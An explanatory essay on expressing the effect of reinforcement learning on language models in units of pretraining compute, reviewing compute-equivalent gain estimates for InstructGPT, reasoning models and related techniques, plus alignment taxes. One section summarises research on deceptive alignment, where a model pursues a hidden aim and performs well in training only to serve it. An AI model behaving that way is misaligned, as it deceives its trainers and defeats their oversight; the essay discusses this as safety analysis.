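# Measuring what reinforcement learning adds to a language model in units of pretraining compute

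## What it means to express the effect of reinforcement learning in pretraining compute

Developers build a large language model in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Later stages make the resulting base model more useful. One of them, reinforcement learning (RL), has the model produce outputs, scores them with a reward, and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. RL has greatly improved language models at tasks such as competition mathematics and programming, and researchers want to know how much of a model's ability comes from it.

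One can express the effect of reinforcement learning (RL) as how many times more pretraining compute would have brought the same improvement. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a training run performs. It offers a common unit for comparing improvements across tests, which benchmark scores do poorly because a ten-point gain may be easy on one test and very hard on another. It can also measure how much extra pretraining would be needed to do without RL, which matters to people who think that a model trained only to predict is safer than one trained to earn reward.

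### One problem under three kinds of training

A school exercise might be to find the smallest positive whole number that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5 and remainder 3 when divided by 7. The answer is 17.

During pretraining, the model processes many pages with exercises like this one. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. When later given the exercise, the base model continues it as such pages tend to continue. It may write a worked solution, the next exercise on the sheet, or a forum reply with a wrong answer, since all of these follow such questions in real text.

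Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but on a collection of good solutions. For example, a solution might list the first numbers that leave remainder 3 when divided by 7, which are 3, 10 and 17, and stop at 17 because it also leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5.

RL does not need a worked solution. In RL with verifiable rewards, the model writes, say, sixteen attempts at the problem, and a program compares each final answer with the correct answer, 17. Suppose four attempts match. Those four get a reward of 1 and the other twelve get 0, and the algorithm makes the tokens of the four more probable and those of the twelve less probable. Because the program checks only the final answer, the model can find methods that nobody demonstrated, but a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation. In the older variant, RL from human feedback,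 the reward comes from a second model that has learned to predict which answers people prefer.

Research on such attempts often uses pass@k and best-of-n. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt at the exercise succeeds independently with probability 0.25, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.75^k, which is 25% for one attempt, 68% for four and 99% for sixteen. Best-of-n means sampling n answers and submitting the one that a scorer rates highest. Best-of-4 would solve the exercise 68% of the time with a perfect scorer, matching pass@4, but only 25% of the time, the same as a single attempt, if the scorer chose at random.

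### Predictors, agents and the case for preferring predictors

A predictive action selector acts by predicting what a good demonstrator would do or what a successful attempt would look like, and its weights have not been optimised for reward. The base model and the model after SFT on human solutions are both predictive action selectors. A reward-optimising agent, such as the model after RL, is a system whose weights have been trained to increase the reward its own actions earn. Both terms describe how a system was trained, not how it works internally.

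The argument for staying with prediction starts from a worry about hidden goals. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes deceptive alignment, in which a model has its own aim and performs well in training only because doing so serves that aim. The paper argues that this becomes likely when the developers' intended goal is much harder to encode in the weights than some simple long-term goal. "Satisfy human preferences" is hard to encode, even for a model that understands the world well. "Predict the next token" is easy, because nearly all the difficulty of prediction lies in understanding the world, which any capable model must do anyway. Next-token training also rewards each prediction separately, so it gives no direct incentive to care about later outcomes, as a deceptive model must. Finally, a model gains little in pretraining from knowing that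 it is a model in training, and it cannot deceive its trainers without that knowledge.

RL could undo these advantages in two ways. First, a good predictor of human text must be able to model people who plan, so it already contains machinery for planning. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that RL might repurpose this machinery to choose the model's own outputs directly. The second way again concerns complexity. A prompt supplies the condition under which the model should predict ("a careful mathematician wrote this"). After RL, the weights have to encode that condition, and a full description of the right sort of helpful agent may take up more room than an agent with a simple goal that works out what the trainers reward. Hubinger and colleagues wrote about RL from human feedback, but neither way depends on where the reward comes from.

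It is also possible that a model trained with RL still predicts text, but on the condition that the text is of the kind that scores well. Hubinger and colleagues call this the RLHF conditioning hypothesis and consider it plausible but uncertain. They cite in its favour a result by Korbak and colleagues that RL with a KL penalty, which penalizes drift from the pretrained model's distribution, approximates a Bayesian update with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as the log-likelihood. They mention as evidence against it that RL-trained models tend to settle on one high-reward way of answering, known as mode collapse, which should not happen if the approximation held. If the hypothesis is true, forgoing RL improves safety less than supporters of doing so hope.

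Some methods that take little compute are therefore hard to assign to either kind of system. Suppose a developer takes the four correct attempts at the exercise and fine-tunes the model on them with the ordinary next-token objective. The loss is that of SFT, but the developer used reward to select the data, and Hubinger and colleagues expect the effect to be essentially that of an RL update. They are only a little more hopeful about decision transformers, models that predict the reward of an output before producing it, so that a user can ask for an output with a stated reward. One advantage is that the user can request exactly as much capability as the model has, but the user can also mistakenly request far more than its training data contained. A decision transformer counts as a predictive action selector by the definition above, but this does not settle whether it keeps the safety of a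 base model.

The same paper raises serious objections to pure predictors. A model asked for an improbably good piece of research may infer that an AI wrote it, and then predict an AI with aims of its own. A predictor may also search over algorithms to help it predict, and its prediction objective gives it no reason to avoid harmful ones. Hubinger and colleagues want predictors to predict only humans, which limits their performance to what some conceivable group of humans could do. Even within that limit, long written reasoning may suffer, because the best way for a model to split up a problem may differ from the human way, and a model that reasons as a human would can't use the better split. They think this is a serious problem for competitiveness. RL on checkable answers lets the model look for its own way to split up a problem, so a comparison between predictors and RL-trained models has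 to measure how much that freedom improves performance.

### The compute-equivalent gain

The number in use is the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), which Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, defined for any technique that improves a model after pretraining. They calculate it in four steps:

1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
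2. Measure the performance p∗ of a model trained with the same compute C, with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to reach p∗.
4. Divide. The CEG is C′/C.

Both C and C′ refer to compute-optimal training, which divides compute between model size and data so that no run with less compute would reach the same performance. The extra compute in step 3 goes into more ordinary pretraining, not into training on text chosen for the task.

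Step 3 usually requires a scaling curve, since nobody has trained a model with exactly the right compute. Here is an invented case. A developer has three base models of one family, trained with 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), and they solve 20%, 30% and 40% of a mathematics benchmark. The points lie on a log-linear curve that rises b = 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute:

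f(C) = 40 + 10 · log₁₀(C / 10²⁴)

The developer applies RL to the largest model, and its score rises to 55%. The pretraining curve reaches 55% at C′ = 10^25.5, or about 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of the RL stage is about 32. Whenever the score rises linearly with the logarithm of pretraining compute, CEG = 10^((p∗ − p)/b), where p and p∗ are the scores before and after RL and b is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in compute.

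The slope b is in the exponent, so small errors in it produce large errors in the CEG. If the three base models had scored 30%, 35% and 40%, the slope would have been 5, and the same fifteen-point gain from RL would have given a CEG of 1,000. The CEG would have been higher only because pretraining improved scores on that benchmark more slowly. Davidson and colleagues warn of this, and they regard the CEG as meaningless when no base model can do the task at any scale. They also doubted their own line for Minerva, a model that Google fine-tuned on scientific text. The line gave a CEG of 1,700 on a benchmark where direct comparison of models showed only that the figure exceeded 67.

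Direct comparison is the more cautious method. If a small model with the technique outscores a larger one of the same family without it, the ratio of their training compute is a lower bound on the CEG, whatever the shape of the curve between them. However, the bound is loose, and in the invented case the developer would learn nothing from this method because there is no base model larger than the RL-trained one.

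A CEG also depends on the scale at which it is measured. Davidson and colleagues note that the gain could equally be defined as the compute a technique saves at constant performance, and that the two definitions agree only if the gain is the same at every scale. Suppose that RL adds 10 points at 10²⁴ FLOP but only 5 at 10²³, and that the gain changes linearly with log compute between them. The four steps give a CEG of 10 at 10²⁴ FLOP, since the base curve needs 10²⁵ FLOP to reach 50%. But an RL-trained model matches the larger base model's 40% at about 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP, a saving of only 4.6 times. Both figures are correct, but extrapolating either one to a larger model requires an assumption that the measurement did not test.

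More pretraining tends to help with many tasks at once, while a technique applied afterwards may help with only a few. So a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 32 on a mathematics test does not make the model as good in general as one with 32 times the pretraining.

### A level and a slope

The CEG describes the effect of an RL stage that a developer has already carried out, though people often read it as a forecast of what more RL would bring. That forecast requires the exchange rate, which compares how quickly performance improves with each kind of compute. It is the number of tenfold increases in RL compute that bring the same gain as one tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

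Suppose RL on the largest of the invented base models begins to have an effect at 10¹⁹ FLOP and from there adds 10 points with every thousandfold increase in RL compute. Pretraining adds 10 points with every tenfold increase in pretraining compute, so the exchange rate is 3.

| RL compute (FLOP) | As a share of pretraining compute | Score | CEG of the RL stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.001% | 40% | 1 |
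| 10²² | 1% | 50% | 10 |
| 10²⁵ | 1,000% | 60% | 100 |
| 10²⁸ | 1,000,000% | 70% | 1,000 |

At 10²² FLOP, the RL stage uses 1% as much compute as pretraining but has the same effect as increasing pretraining compute tenfold. Yet ten times more RL compute would raise the CEG only from 10 to about 21.5. When both lines are straight, CEG = (R/R₀)^(1/k), where R is the RL compute, R₀ is the point where it starts to have an effect, and k is the exchange rate. A high CEG can thus come from a favourable exchange rate or from increasing RL compute far beyond a very small R₀.

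The developer's next decision depends on the slope and on how much compute the two stages already use. To go from 50% to 60%, it can raise RL compute to 10²⁵ FLOP, or raise pretraining compute to 10²⁵ FLOP and leave the RL stage as it is, assuming that the gains from the two stages add up. Both options require almost the same amount of additional compute. To go from 60% to 70%, RL alone would require 10²⁸ FLOP, while pretraining alone would require 10²⁶, a hundred times less.

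The invented exchange rate is close to a real estimate by Toby Ord of the University of Oxford. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he estimates that RL compute must grow about a millionfold to match a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, or six tenfold increases in RL for two in pretraining. Epoch AI objects in *How persistent is the inference cost burden* that the data on RL scaling is thin. Ord still considers RL good value so far, because developers started with so little RL compute that the early tenfold increases cost very little. He also thinks the straight lines in the published charts are the middle parts of S-shaped curves. If so, an exchange rate holds only over the measured range.

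### Alignment taxes

An alignment tax is the extra resources a safer method needs to reach a given performance. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022) separates three kinds of tax that people tend to conflate. A performance tax is a loss of capability compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, compute and payment for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one.

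Leike proposes to express the performance tax in inference compute, the compute a model uses each time it answers. If the aligned model needs T% more of it to regain the lost performance, the tax is T%. A model that must always run best-of-2 generates two answers instead of one, so its tax is 100%. For a model that needs best-of-4 on 10% of tasks, Leike multiplies four by 10% to get a tax of 40%, but this includes the compute those tasks would have used anyway. Average compute per task is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times that of a single answer, so the tax is 30%.

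How much tax a developer can accept depends on what the model is for. Leike thinks even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch suppliers. For AI systems that do alignment research, he would accept ten or even a hundred times the cost in some circumstances. If such research would cost 1% of a new model's development budget before tax, a 1,000% tax would raise that to 11%.

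RL plays opposite roles in Leike's post and in the debate about predictors. Leike treats the pretrained model as the unaligned baseline and RL from human feedback as part of the remedy, and he notes that people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model with this training to the 175-billion-parameter base model GPT-3. For someone who fears reward-optimising agents, leaving RL out is the safety measure, and the lost performance is its tax. A developer who makes up that loss with a larger pretraining run turns the performance tax into a development tax, and probably a delay as well.

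Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, gives a more formal definition that measures something else. It assumes that a model represents safety and each capability as directions in the space of its internal activations. The tax rate is the squared length of the projection of the safety direction (a vector of length 1) onto the subspace that the capability directions span. It runs from 0, where the developer can improve safety without reducing capability, to 1, where the safety direction lies wholly within that subspace. With a single capability at an angle of 60 degrees to safety, the rate is cos² 60° = 0.25. The definition suits small adjustments to an existing model, but it does not include compute, so it cannot measure how much more pretraining a developer would need after leaving out a whole stage of training.

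### The choice of baseline

The CEG of RL equals the tax of forgoing RL only if the CEG compares RL with the best predictor that the developer could have used instead. Most comparisons use a bare base model as the baseline, because that is what the RL stage started from. So even if such a comparison finds that RL is worth a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, a developer who gives up RL may not need a hundred times the compute.

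In the earlier example, the developer's base model scores 40% at 10²⁴ FLOP. If an RL stage raises the score to 60%, which the base curve reaches at 10²⁶ FLOP, the CEG is 100. But a developer who gave up RL would still improve on the bare base model by fine-tuning on good solutions, writing better prompts and perhaps sampling several answers and selecting one. If this brings the predictor to 50% at 10²⁴ FLOP, and the improved predictor gains the same 10 points per tenfold increase in compute as before, it reaches 60% at 10²⁵ FLOP and the tax is a factor of 10. The other factor of 10 in the CEG comes from improvements available without RL. Since the bare base model is itself one of the available predictors, the tax is at most the CEG measured against it. When a paper reports several baselines, Davidson and colleagues likewise use the best one, which lowers the CEG.

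The comparison has to include inference compute. If the improved predictor in the example relies on best-of-4, it uses four times as much compute per answer, which the figure "ten times the pretraining" leaves out. The RL-trained model may also use extra inference compute, because much of its advantage can come from the longer reasoning that, as Ord argues, RL makes productive. A fair comparison gives both systems the same inference budget or states the difference. A larger pretraining run also increases the compute needed for each answer. Under the usual rule for compute-optimal training, model size grows with the square root of compute, so a model trained with ten times the compute has about 3.2 times the parameters and needs roughly 3.2 times the compute per token.

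Which predictors count as available depends partly on safety. A developer could distil an RL-trained model into a predictor by training it to imitate the model's outputs, and might get a high score with little compute. But someone still had to run the RL, and Hubinger and colleagues specifically warn against predicting other AI systems, since those systems may be unsafe. A baseline distilled from an RL-trained model therefore understates the tax for anyone who wants no reward-optimising agent at any stage of the process.

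The tax has no finite value when RL takes a model beyond anything a predictor of humans could produce. The predictor's curve then flattens out below p∗, and no amount of pretraining compute is enough to reach it. The CEG formula will still return a number if someone extrapolates with a straight line until it reaches p∗.

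## Estimates from the benchmark scores of released models

Davidson and colleagues made the first estimates of the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) using only test scores that other researchers had published. They estimated the CEG of fourteen techniques from earlier papers, mostly by directly comparing a small model that used the technique with a larger one that did not. Where a benchmark had several such pairs, they usually kept the highest ratio of training compute. Most of the techniques had an estimated CEG above 5, and many above 20, although the extra training typically took less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining.

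These older figures describe GPT-3, PaLM (a large Google model from 2022) and other models of that period, which developers built before RL with verifiable rewards became a normal stage of training. But they include one clear case of RL, and the later estimates have most of the same problems.

### InstructGPT

OpenAI made InstructGPT from GPT-3 in two steps. It first fine-tuned the model on about 13,000 demonstrations of people following instructions. It then trained a reward model on human comparisons between answers and used it to train the model with RL. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the first step took about 0.14% as much compute as pretraining and the second about 0.17%.

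Human judges compared each model's responses with those of a fine-tuned baseline, and a model's score was the share of comparisons it won. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) improved on the score of GPT-3 with a good prompt by more than a 30-fold increase in model size did. RL then raised the score by more than a 130-fold increase in size did. OpenAI trained every size of GPT-3 on the same 300 billion tokens, so compute grew in proportion to size, and the same ratios apply to compute. Multiplying 30 by 130 gives the published CEG of more than 3,900 for instruction following.

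The factor of 30 is uncertain. In a footnote to the same calculation, Davidson and colleagues use 4 instead, which they multiply by 130 to get 520. The product also exceeds the range OpenAI tested, because its largest model had only about 130 times as many parameters as its smallest. The relevant figure for the effect of RL alone is 130, which compares the RL-trained model with one fine-tuned only to imitate demonstrations. This is close to the comparison that someone considering giving up RL would want.

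Davidson and colleagues, however, call this measure overly optimistic because the figure of 130 is based on how much people liked the answers, which is what RL was optimising. Results on ordinary language benchmarks were mixed. InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters outscored GPT-3 with 175 billion on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, and on two summarisation tests, CNN/DM and TL;DR. The CEG on these three tests is again above 130, but it includes the gain from SFT because the baseline is GPT-3 without fine-tuning. On many other benchmarks, InstructGPT was little or no better than GPT-3.

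Davidson and colleagues give WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI taught to use a web browser, a CEG above 220 on TruthfulQA. This figure is not a second RL estimate, because the system combined browsing, human demonstrations and best-of-n selection by a reward model, and the published scores are not enough to isolate any contribution from RL.

### Gains of similar size without reinforcement learning

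Several techniques in the same collection gave large gains with little or no RL. The figures below come from Davidson and colleagues, and each refers to the benchmarks where the technique did well.

| Technique | CEG | Extra training, as a share of pretraining compute | Inference compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT and RL from human feedback (InstructGPT) | above 3,900 | 0.31% | unchanged |
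| Imitating the answers of larger models (Orca) | about 10 | 2.5% | unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own checked solutions | above 22 | 0.04% | unchanged |
| Choosing among 100 answers with a verifier | above 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | above 9 | none | 10 times |

Orca is a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from detailed explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests. OpenAI had not disclosed ChatGPT's training compute, so Davidson and colleagues assumed it was between the compute of GPT-3 and a tenth of the estimated compute of GPT-4. That range is 4 to 24 times Orca's compute, and the CEG of 10 is its geometric midpoint. The method can't improve the largest models, since it needs a better model as the teacher. It also doesn't help a developer who wants to avoid RL entirely, because OpenAI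 had used RL on the teachers.

The third row is a borderline case between SFT and RL, of the kind that Hubinger and colleagues discuss. The model wrote programming puzzles and solutions, a Python interpreter checked the solutions, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the correct ones. In a separate experiment from the same research, a small model scored 7.5% before fine-tuning, 21.5% after fine-tuning on a larger model's unchecked solutions, and 38.2% after fine-tuning on checked ones instead. Checking more than doubled the gain, from 14 points to about 31.

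Such techniques lower the alignment tax of forgoing RL if they can be used without it. But the gains from combining them probably do not multiply. Davidson and colleagues suspect that a second technique adds less to a model that already has the first, though they had too little data to measure this.

### Turning score points into compute

Where no suitable pair of models existed, Davidson and colleagues converted benchmark points into compute. Their clearest example is process-based feedback, a way to train a verifier for mathematics. A standard verifier learns to predict whether a solution's final answer is right. With process-based feedback, people mark each step of the reasoning, and the verifier learns to predict those marks. The method changes how the system selects among solutions and involves no RL on the model that writes them.

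The new feedback raised the score by about 8 points. With the standard verifier, a model with roughly 200 times the pretraining compute scored 72% and the smaller model 52%, so the extra compute was worth 20 points. If the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, then 8 points are worth

200^(8/20) ≈ 8

or about eight times the pretraining compute. The calculation stays within the range that the two models cover. It is still sensitive to small errors. A gain of 6 points would have given a CEG of about 5, and a gain of 10 points a CEG of about 14.

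Extrapolating beyond the range of the released models' scores is much riskier. Davidson and colleagues applied the same method to LATS, a program that has a model search through possible actions and learn from its failures. On a question-answering test, LATS scored 39 points more than an earlier agent. GPT-4 had outscored GPT-3.5 by only 15 points with about ten times the compute, so the formula gives LATS a compute multiplier of 10^(39/15), or about 400. They describe this estimate as very uncertain, because the line is based on only two data points and the gain is more than twice the 15-point gap between them.

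The method fails for Minerva, which Google made from PaLM. When Minerva generated many solutions to each problem and submitted the most common answer, its CEG on the MATH benchmark was 1,200,000. Matching that gain through pretraining would take about 4.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP even for the smallest PaLM model, which has 8 billion parameters. That is over two thousand times the estimated compute of GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues say that some of their Minerva figures seem implausibly high and attribute this to the straight-line fit.

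The other results for Minerva support that diagnosis. Voting multiplied the CEG by about 700 on MATH, from 1,700 to 1,200,000, but raised it only from 5 to 6 on GSM8K, a set of easier mathematics problems. PaLM was probably still on the flat lower part of an S-shaped curve on MATH, where a fitted line has too small a slope and so inflates the CEG. This seems more likely than voting being worth a 700-fold increase in pretraining for one kind of mathematics and a 1.2-fold increase for another.

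### Weaknesses of the 2023 estimates

The definition of the CEG assumes compute-optimal training, but few of the models were trained that way. Google had trained the largest PaLM model on too little text for its size, so extra pretraining looked less helpful than it could have been, and the CEG of any technique looked larger. Davidson and colleagues tested how much this mattered by repeating their estimate for step-by-step prompting with a newer family of models. The CEG was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight benchmarks, compared with more than 9 on the best benchmarks for PaLM. On the eighth, the larger model scored worse than the smaller one, which produced a meaningless figure of 0.05. Davidson and colleagues attribute the drop partly to better-trained models and partly to tests with less mathematics.

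The InstructGPT comparison has a similar flaw. The usual rule for compute-optimal training is roughly 20 tokens of text per parameter, but the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two per parameter and the 1.3-billion-parameter version on about 230. Training the large model on too little text inflates the CEG, while training the small one on too much deflates it, and we cannot determine from the scores alone which error is greater.

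Selection is harder to correct for. Researchers who introduce a technique may choose the benchmarks on which it does best. They are also more likely to compare it with a larger model when the result favors the technique, and nobody can calculate a CEG without that comparison. Davidson and colleagues therefore warn that the highest figures may be high because more pretraining happened to help little on the benchmarks used. In two cases, one of them Orca, they also had to compare models from different families, with different architectures and training data.

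They estimate that typical gains are equivalent to one or two tenfold increases in pretraining compute, and they consider the whole set of figures informative despite having little confidence in any single one. That is reasonable for random errors, which tend to cancel out over many estimates, but selective reporting pushes nearly all of the figures upward. They recommend controlled experiments with one model family, compute-optimal training and benchmarks chosen in advance. A follow-up for SaferAI, which works on AI risk assessment, was meant to prepare such experiments, but the writeup carries a warning that it is incomplete and contains a lot of guesswork.

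### Reasoning models

In 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI used the CEG to study reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024 and the full o1 in December. According to Epoch, OpenAI trained o1 with fine-tuning on written reasoning as well as RL, so an estimate of o1's gain covers both.

Epoch replaced the straight line with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off at the top and bottom of the scale. It fitted this curve to the pretraining compute and scores of one family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, then used it to calculate the CEG of each reasoning model over its non-reasoning counterpart.

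A sigmoid can't predict a score above 100%, but it makes the CEG far more sensitive to small differences in score near the top of the scale than in the middle. If the odds of a correct answer, p/(1 − p), grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) with every tenfold increase in compute, a model at 50% would need about 1.2 times the compute to reach 52%. A model at 95% would need about 3.4 times the compute to reach 97%. A few mislabelled questions might account for a two-point difference.

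Epoch AI found a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of about 9 for o1 over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. It repeated the calculation on two mathematics benchmarks, MATH level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, and with o1-preview and o3 as the reasoning models. It also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The results ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. Epoch thinks the reasoning models most likely used less than 20% more training compute than their counterparts, which would be a small increase for a gain of that size.

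The size of the gain varied between tests, even for one model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, allowed up to 64,000 output tokens, had a CEG four times higher on Mock AIME than on GPQA Diamond. The gain was larger on Mock AIME than on MATH for the GPT models, but larger on MATH for Claude. So the difficulty or subject of a test does not by itself predict how much reasoning training will help.

Epoch AI also looked at every benchmark in its collection with scores for both members of a pair. Scores showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of them and rose by more than five percentage points on most of the others. Two of the weak cases were GeoBench, where the model guesses where a photograph was taken, and a test of creative writing. Epoch suspects that training helps most where a program can check the answer, and that images pose a separate obstacle. Neither explanation fits every case. Reasoning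 models did better on VPCT, which also uses images. On AidanBench, a test of creative, open-ended answers, o1 outscored GPT-4.5, a later non-reasoning model that OpenAI had probably trained with more compute.

The 10% is also weak evidence about ordinary work, since benchmarks consist mostly of closed questions with checkable answers. A random sample of what people ask language models to do might contain a much larger share of tasks with a CEG near 1.

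### Guessed pairs and extended curves

The estimates depend on knowing which non-reasoning model a reasoning model came from, and the developers have not disclosed this. Epoch AI paired o3 with GPT-4o but considered it quite possible that o3 came from GPT-4.1. The choice makes a large difference on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. In the data that Epoch AI published in September 2026, o3 scores 147.1, which is 17.7 points above GPT-4o (129.4) and 9.6 points above GPT-4.1 (137.5).

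For Claude, the estimate assumes that 3.7 Sonnet is the October 2024 version of 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Anthropic described 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as an upgraded version of 3.5 Sonnet, but an upgrade can include more than reasoning training. The October version of 3.5 Sonnet already scored 4.3 points more on the ECI than the June version, and nobody attributes that rise to reasoning training. 3.7 Sonnet scored 7.5 points more than the October version. If even half of that gain came from the same kinds of improvement as the earlier rise, the true CEG of reasoning training would be much lower than the calculated one.

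The baseline models in these pairs, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are finished chat models that their developers had already trained with RL from human feedback. Epoch's CEG therefore measures what reasoning training added to such a model and leaves out what the earlier RL contributed. It also includes the effect of longer thinking, which Epoch AI credits with about half of the gain for Claude and Ord credits with most of the gain in the first move to reasoning models. Some of the measured gain may also come from more careful tuning of the newer model in a pair.

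The estimate also assumes that the models on the fitted curve differ only in compute. Later models in a family tend to have both more compute and better pretraining methods, and the curve attributes the whole improvement to compute. If every tenfold increase in compute came with methods that made the compute three times as effective, the curve would show the result of a 30-fold increase as that of a tenfold one, and a measured CEG of 10 would really be 30. Epoch AI acknowledges that this bias may have led it to underestimate the gain. If the reasoning model itself also had better pretraining, however, the gain would be overestimated.

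The compute figures are also somewhat uncertain. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the training compute of GPT-4o is 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which Epoch inferred from benchmark scores. If the study of reasoning models used the same figure, its calculation was partly circular, because it related scores to a compute estimate based on scores.

If that figure is correct, a CEG of 9 corresponds to a pretraining run of about 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a CEG of 100 to 3.8 × 10²⁷. The largest run in the same data is xAI's Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP including RL, so the upper end of Epoch's range extrapolates the curve beyond any model in the data. Epoch AI adds that there isn't enough text for a pretraining run many orders of magnitude larger than Grok 4, and that making up the shortfall with synthetic text would probably change the curve. These objections apply less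 to a central value of about 10 than to the range, since it requires much less extrapolation, but the same scores would also be compatible with a true value of 3 or 30.

### Faster progress since April 2024

The effect of RL might also show up in the overall speed of progress. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the best ECI score at each date from December 2021 to December 2025. In the best fit, the rate of improvement rose on 8 April 2024 from about 8 to about 15 points per year. The 90% interval for the ratio of the two rates is 1.3 to 3.1. When Epoch resampled the data, two lines beat a single line in 80% to 90% of cases, depending on the criterion. Epoch did not compare the two lines with a smoothly accelerating curve.

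The 90% interval for the date, March 2023 to August 2024, ends before the release of o1-preview, so the change is hard to attribute to reasoning models. A post on the forum LessWrong, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, raises the same difficulty for the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, which the research organisation METR tracks. The faster trend in task length began around February or March 2024, and several models without built-in reasoning lie on it.

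Epoch's own scores are consistent with this. The best non-reasoning models gained almost 7 points between GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October, or about 13 per year. That is closer to the later rate than to the earlier one, although each model's score has an uncertainty of several points. Something other than reasoning training was speeding up progress in those months. It may have been another kind of RL, better data or larger models, but the index doesn't show which.

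The timing is not strong evidence against reasoning models either. Epoch required its two lines to meet, so the fit could not include a sudden jump. If the first reasoning models brought a jump in late 2024, the fit might approximate it by starting the steeper line some months too early.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allowed for a jump and compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted later scores from earlier ones. On the ECI, METR's task lengths and a combined mathematics index, the best predictions came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several other accelerating curves predicted the scores nearly as well.

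A fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. The model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not used RL to train models for these conditions. That would fit the view that RL helps mainly on the kinds of tasks it trains models to do. But the data covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a change in trend is hard to detect.

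More recent data gives much the same result. According to Epoch AI, by September 2026 the best reasoning models had been gaining 14 points per year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models between March 2023 and February 2025. These rates are not CEGs, because progress per year also depends on how quickly developers increase compute and improve their methods. Developers were changing several things at once around the time of the first reasoning models. Epoch AI names heavier use of RL, more inference compute, and models that write out their reasoning. The faster trend makes a large effect of RL on mathematics and programming more plausible, but we cannot work out from it how much pretraining would have had the same effect.

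### Estimates for newer models

Neither of Epoch's two analyses from 2026 includes a CEG, and the figure of about 10 is for models that are now far behind the best. Undisclosed training compute is one obstacle to updating it. The data in Epoch AI's trend analysis has no training compute for o1 or o3, and its range for GPT-5 is 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which alone would make a CEG uncertain by a factor of ten. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *10x more training compute 5x greater task length kind of*, describes the same problem and notes that the older models with better compute figures predate RL with verifiable rewards.

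An estimate may still be possible for models whose developers disclose more. DeepSeek published enough about its non-reasoning model V3 and its reasoning model R1 for Epoch AI to estimate their compute at 3.4 × 10²⁴ and 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But there is no set of smaller and larger DeepSeek models from which to draw a pretraining curve.

A rough substitute is to use the slope from another model family. Meta trained three sizes of Llama 3.1 on about the same amount of text, so their training compute is roughly proportional to their size. Per tenfold increase in compute, the ECI score rose by 10.8 points between the 8 and 70 billion parameter models, but by only 4.6 points between the 70 and 405 billion parameter models. The table applies both slopes to Epoch AI's ECI scores for five pairs of models.

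| Non-reasoning and reasoning model | Gain in ECI points | CEG at 10.8 points per tenfold increase | CEG at 4.6 points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Nov 2024) and o1 | 13.3 | 17 | 810 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Oct 2024) and 3.7 Sonnet | 7.5 | 5 | 44 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 6.6 | 4 | 28 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct and Thinking (Jul 2025) | 5.7 | 3 | 18 |
| Kimi K2 and K2 Thinking | 5.5 | 3 | 16 |

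Apart from the OpenAI pair, the gains are similar in size, between 5.5 and 7.5 points. The results are so uncertain because the gains have to be converted into compute, and a slope from a different model family is only slightly better than no slope. The gain measured for R1 is probably too small. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek had partly distilled V3, the baseline, from an earlier version of R1, so V3 already had some of the benefit of RL.

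For the newest models, the baseline is an even greater obstacle than compute. Epoch AI treats every model released after GPT-4.5, in February 2025, as a reasoning model, including the plain versions of Qwen3 and Kimi K2 in the table, so its non-reasoning trend stops at GPT-4.5, which scored 137.6. The highest score in its September 2026 data is 162.5, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Converting that score into pretraining compute would require extending the non-reasoning curve by about 25 points, but the best non-reasoning models gained only 11 points in the two years from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Developers are better placed to make this estimate because they know their own compute and have the model from which each RL run started.

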